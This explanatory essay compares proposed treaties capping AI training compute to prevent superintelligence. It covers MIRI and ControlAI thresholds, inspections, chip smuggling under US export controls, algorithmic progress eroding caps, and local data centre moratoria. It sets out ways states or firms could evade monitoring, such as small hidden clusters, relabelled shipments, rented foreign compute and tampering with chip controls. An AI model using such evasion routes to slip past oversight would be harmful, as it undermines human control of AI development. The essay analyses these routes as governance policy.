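Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In 2023 he helped write a proposed treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban training with more than 10^24 operations. ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and sets the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher. Models had grown in the meantime. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 with more than 10^25 operations, all of which the original limit would have banned.

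The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, proposes much tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs and too high a limit could be disastrous. The ban would cover models a little behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

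| | 2023 draft | ControlAI's later plans | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 operations | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| Licence or monitoring above | 10^21 | 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Computing sites covered | Large concentrations of advanced hardware, which governments report | Sites above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s | Clusters of more than 16 H100s |
| Who could change the limits | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | A safety board in each national regulator | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
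| Response to violations or refusal | Reports to the UN Security Council | Export controls, sanctions, shared intelligence | The same kinds of pressure, then cyber or military action |

The limits on sites help enforce the limits on training. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They would pass MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about a week. Someone could still link many small clusters, so MIRI would also restrict research on training a model across scattered computers.

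MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join later. Owners of larger clusters would have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would hand over the code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run. A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection at short notice, as members of the chemical weapons treaty can. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, twice as long as in the 2023 draft.

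Inspectors also need a way to tell training from ordinary use, and Scher describes several. Groups of chips constantly exchange large updates during training but exchange very little when answering customers' questions, so a slow connection between groups would obstruct training and barely affect ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work an owner had declared and compare the results. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips themselves, so that they could reveal their location, connect only to approved chips and stop after a set amount of work. But a government that owns the chips has the time and skill to tamper with them, which Scher calls a major weakness of present hardware. If every other check failed, inspectors could cut the power to the building.

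### When a country refuses

Nobody punished Britain for licensing research cloning after the UN declaration against it. The draft AI treaties are far harsher towards outsiders, because their supporters think one country's superintelligence could kill everyone. Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. MIRI would also let members attack a facility as a last resort, provided they explained their reasons publicly and stopped once the project ended. The page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

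Yudkowsky and Soares expect few governments to refuse the treaty, because one that understood the danger would no more want to build superintelligence than to start a nuclear war. This is a good answer if governments come to share their view of the risk. But they admit that a leader who thinks superintelligence will probably bring wealth, with a small chance of disaster, might well take the gamble. The treaty would then depend on threats, and the country making them would have to persuade its own public that stopping a data centre abroad was worth a war. Scher concedes that AI, unlike nuclear or chemical weapons, is not yet something everybody regards as dangerous.

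### Chips that nobody can find

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and concluded that inspectors could probably control the chips they knew about and track new ones from the factory. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

How hard a data centre is to hide depends on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd beside such a small building, so satellites can usually spot it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one test cited, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make it harder to find.

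MIRI's limit of 16 chips is therefore far too low for satellites to enforce. Inspectors would need sales records, whistleblowers and owners who obeyed the law. Scher hopes most owners would obey, because 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and companies own most clusters of that size. Records could account for most chips, since Epoch AI can name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still be unable to account for about a million.

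### Four years of export controls

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the proposed treaties, these controls are meant to keep an American lead rather than to halt AI, and China has strong reasons to evade them. They are therefore a much better guide to what would happen if a large country refused to join a treaty than to how a treaty would work if China had signed it and helped to enforce it.

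Smugglers have moved restricted chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Ferreira's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (September 2026) describes a trade worth billions of dollars, and Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (October 2026) reports that American officials found gaps in Nvidia's checks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises five federal prosecutions. Prosecutors allege that smugglers used companies that looked legitimate, sent goods through Southeast Asia and changed the labels. The Commerce Department now requires licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries, but exempts some American firms.

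Nobody outside the chip-smuggling trade knows its full size. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it at a hearing on 3 December, but McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, still lists the number of diverted chips as an unanswered question.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, much as Zhang's patients travelled to Mexico for a procedure that American rules blocked. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipping them there does not apply. Epoch AI leaves rented computing out of its figures for China, and there is no good public measure of it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only MIRI's draft agreement would restrict cloud services for countries outside the treaty. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would address the problem by requiring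 cloud companies to check who their customers are.

Chinese manufacturers have replaced some of the chips that American export controls keep out of China. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that they supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after tighter American rules paused Nvidia's official sales. That comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

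American policy has also been unsteady. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a more advanced chip than the one whose sale the government had stopped. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant. Like the rules on fetal tissue, chip controls are mostly decisions an administration can change by itself.

Even so, the controls seem to have kept China short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen. Smuggling on the reported scale would not close a gap of millions of chips. But Dario Amodei puts the gap between the two countries' models at 6 to 12 months or less, which is much smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Distillation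 and rented computing may partly explain this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that national totals also exaggerate the advantage of any one developer, because most American chips are not training frontier models.

Nobody has measured how much faster Chinese developers would have advanced without the controls. Economists who studied the 2001 funding limit could compare stem cells with RNA interference, which the limit did not cover, but no similar field of AI uses the same chips and is exempt from the controls.

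A compute cap would have to meet a much higher standard than export controls, because a leak too small to undermine export controls would defeat either treaty. Suppose that the 100,000 smuggled chips were all H100s and were gathered in one place. They would be about half a percent of the world's supply, too few to threaten the American lead. But at full speed they could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^27 in about four months. Real training is slower, perhaps by half, but that hardly changes the result. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

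### How a fixed cap loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement halves in about 7.6 months and falls to one twenty-seventh after three years, so a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time.

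The rate is uncertain, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the requirement to halve | Share still needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 1/8 |
| Threefold (2024 estimate) | 7.6 months | 1/27 |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 1/1,000 |

The threefold figure is the best estimate available, but it covers a period before AI systems did much AI research, so the rate could now be higher. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

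DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as MIRI's cap would allow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the cap about 15 months later, in spring 2026. A capability that needs a hundred times the cap today would be achievable within it in a little over four years.

By the same arithmetic, cheating gets harder to detect. A violation that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 1,000 in two years and about 100 in four, few enough to fit in a shipping container. Chips also get faster, which shrinks the site further. To stay as strict for three years, MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to less than one. That is only a few times the power of a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and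 think it would be wrong to try.

A statutory limit on the number of operations used to train an AI model would weaken every year unless legislators updated it, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research doesn't have this problem, because human embryos develop no faster now than they did in 1990, when Parliament set the limit.

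The treaty drafts therefore let somebody lower the limit. Aguirre would give an international agency that power. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Embryo research limits changed in the opposite direction, with Germany moving its import date and Britain adding permitted purposes to allow more research. Lowering a compute cap would ban work that people were already doing legally, and the companies affected would resist each reduction.

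MIRI also proposes restricting research to slow the improvement itself. Its draft would forbid some work on better training methods and more efficient chips, with exceptions for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points, because compliance looks hard to check. A reader of the forum post announcing *A Narrow Path* also thought that plan's main weakness was the difficulty of blocking better algorithms by watching data centres.

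Knowledge about training AI models is much more like knowledge about cloning than like uranium. A team can develop a new training method on a modest number of chips, and once the team publishes it, nobody can withdraw it.

### Moratoria on data centres

American states and towns have meanwhile begun to restrict hardware for different reasons. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new ones in state legislatures and Congress over 12 months. Only 11 percent of the bills for the 2026 sessions offered or increased incentives to build, compared with 32 percent in an earlier set.

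New York went furthest in restricting data centres. In June, French (2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*) reported that the legislature had approved a one-year halt to permits for large data centres and measures to protect households. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year pause in July. Long and Webb (2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*) found that supporters of the industry feared other Democrats would copy the pause. By early December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul's desk, according to Dalban (2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

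Few other states have followed, but many local governments have acted. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, though governors and state lawmakers were hesitant (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Virginia legislators proposed moratoria in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*). In Washington state, Governor Bob Ferguson supports tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups want a moratorium to protect vulnerable communities (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

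Bernard attributes the movement mainly to data centres' environmental effects and the nuisance to people living nearby, joined more recently by a wider backlash against AI. The first two motives resemble those behind opposition to a power station or a motorway. A resident who objects to higher electricity bills may have no opinion about what the computers do, and might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built somewhere else. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments should hold companies accountable, which a pause on building does not do by itself.

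It is not yet clear how many projects the pauses have cancelled and how many have moved elsewhere. A developer turned away by one county can often build in the next. To measure the effect, researchers would need to track planned capacity in places with and without a moratorium and see whether the total fell or only its distribution changed. The industry as a whole shows no sign of a halt. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year.

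A local moratorium is also poorly targeted as a limit on frontier AI. It blocks new data centres whether they would be used to train models or to answer customers' questions, and it leaves every existing one running. A company that could not build might even shift some of its existing chips from serving customers to training.

### Whether moral opposition could support a cap

American officials support chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China, and residents support data centre moratoria mainly to protect their bills and surroundings. Miotti and MIRI want a cap because they fear extinction, and would accept superintelligence if somebody showed that it was safe. So a limit on hardware can exist without a moral backlash against AI, as four years of export controls show.

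A cap on computing might hold better without a moral backlash against AI. People could accept Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research without agreeing about what an embryo is. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar coalition, since people who worry about mass unemployment or war could support a halt even if they thought AI would never escape control. Someone who thinks that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits has little reason to prefer a limit of 10^24 operations to one of 10^27, and might see any limit as permission to build AI below it.

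A cap would be hard to maintain because it would need support for a long time. MIRI expects that a halt might have to last for decades, and the burden would grow as the limit tightened and customers thought about the products they were missing. Fear may fade if nothing terrible happens, but moral opinion can be much steadier, as Gallup's polls on human cloning show. A cap that depended on moral conviction would need one that most people do not now hold.

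Moral opposition would help most with the parts of a treaty that inspectors can't check. A guard with a list can control what leaves a chip factory, but enforcing a ban on research would depend on scientists who think the work is wrong, or at least reckless, and are willing to report a colleague. Such scientists would be rarer in a country whose researchers thought the ban was an American trick to stay ahead.

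Several of these disputes can be tested. The 10,000-chip estimate rests on a single analysis, which governments could replace by hiding a few clusters of 1,000 chips and seeing whether inspectors found them. An audit matching Nvidia's sales to the chips' current locations would show how many had gone missing. New measurements of the compute needed for a fixed capability would show whether a cap stays effective for years or months. If Chinese models fell further behind American ones as training runs grew, that would be evidence that hardware was holding Chinese developers back, though a crackdown on distillation could also widen the gap.

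The motives behind local opposition will be easier to judge when New York's pause ends in 2027. If residents then accept data centres whose owners pay for the power and water they use, they were mainly objecting to the costs. If they ask for another pause even after companies have covered those costs, more of them may object to AI itself.
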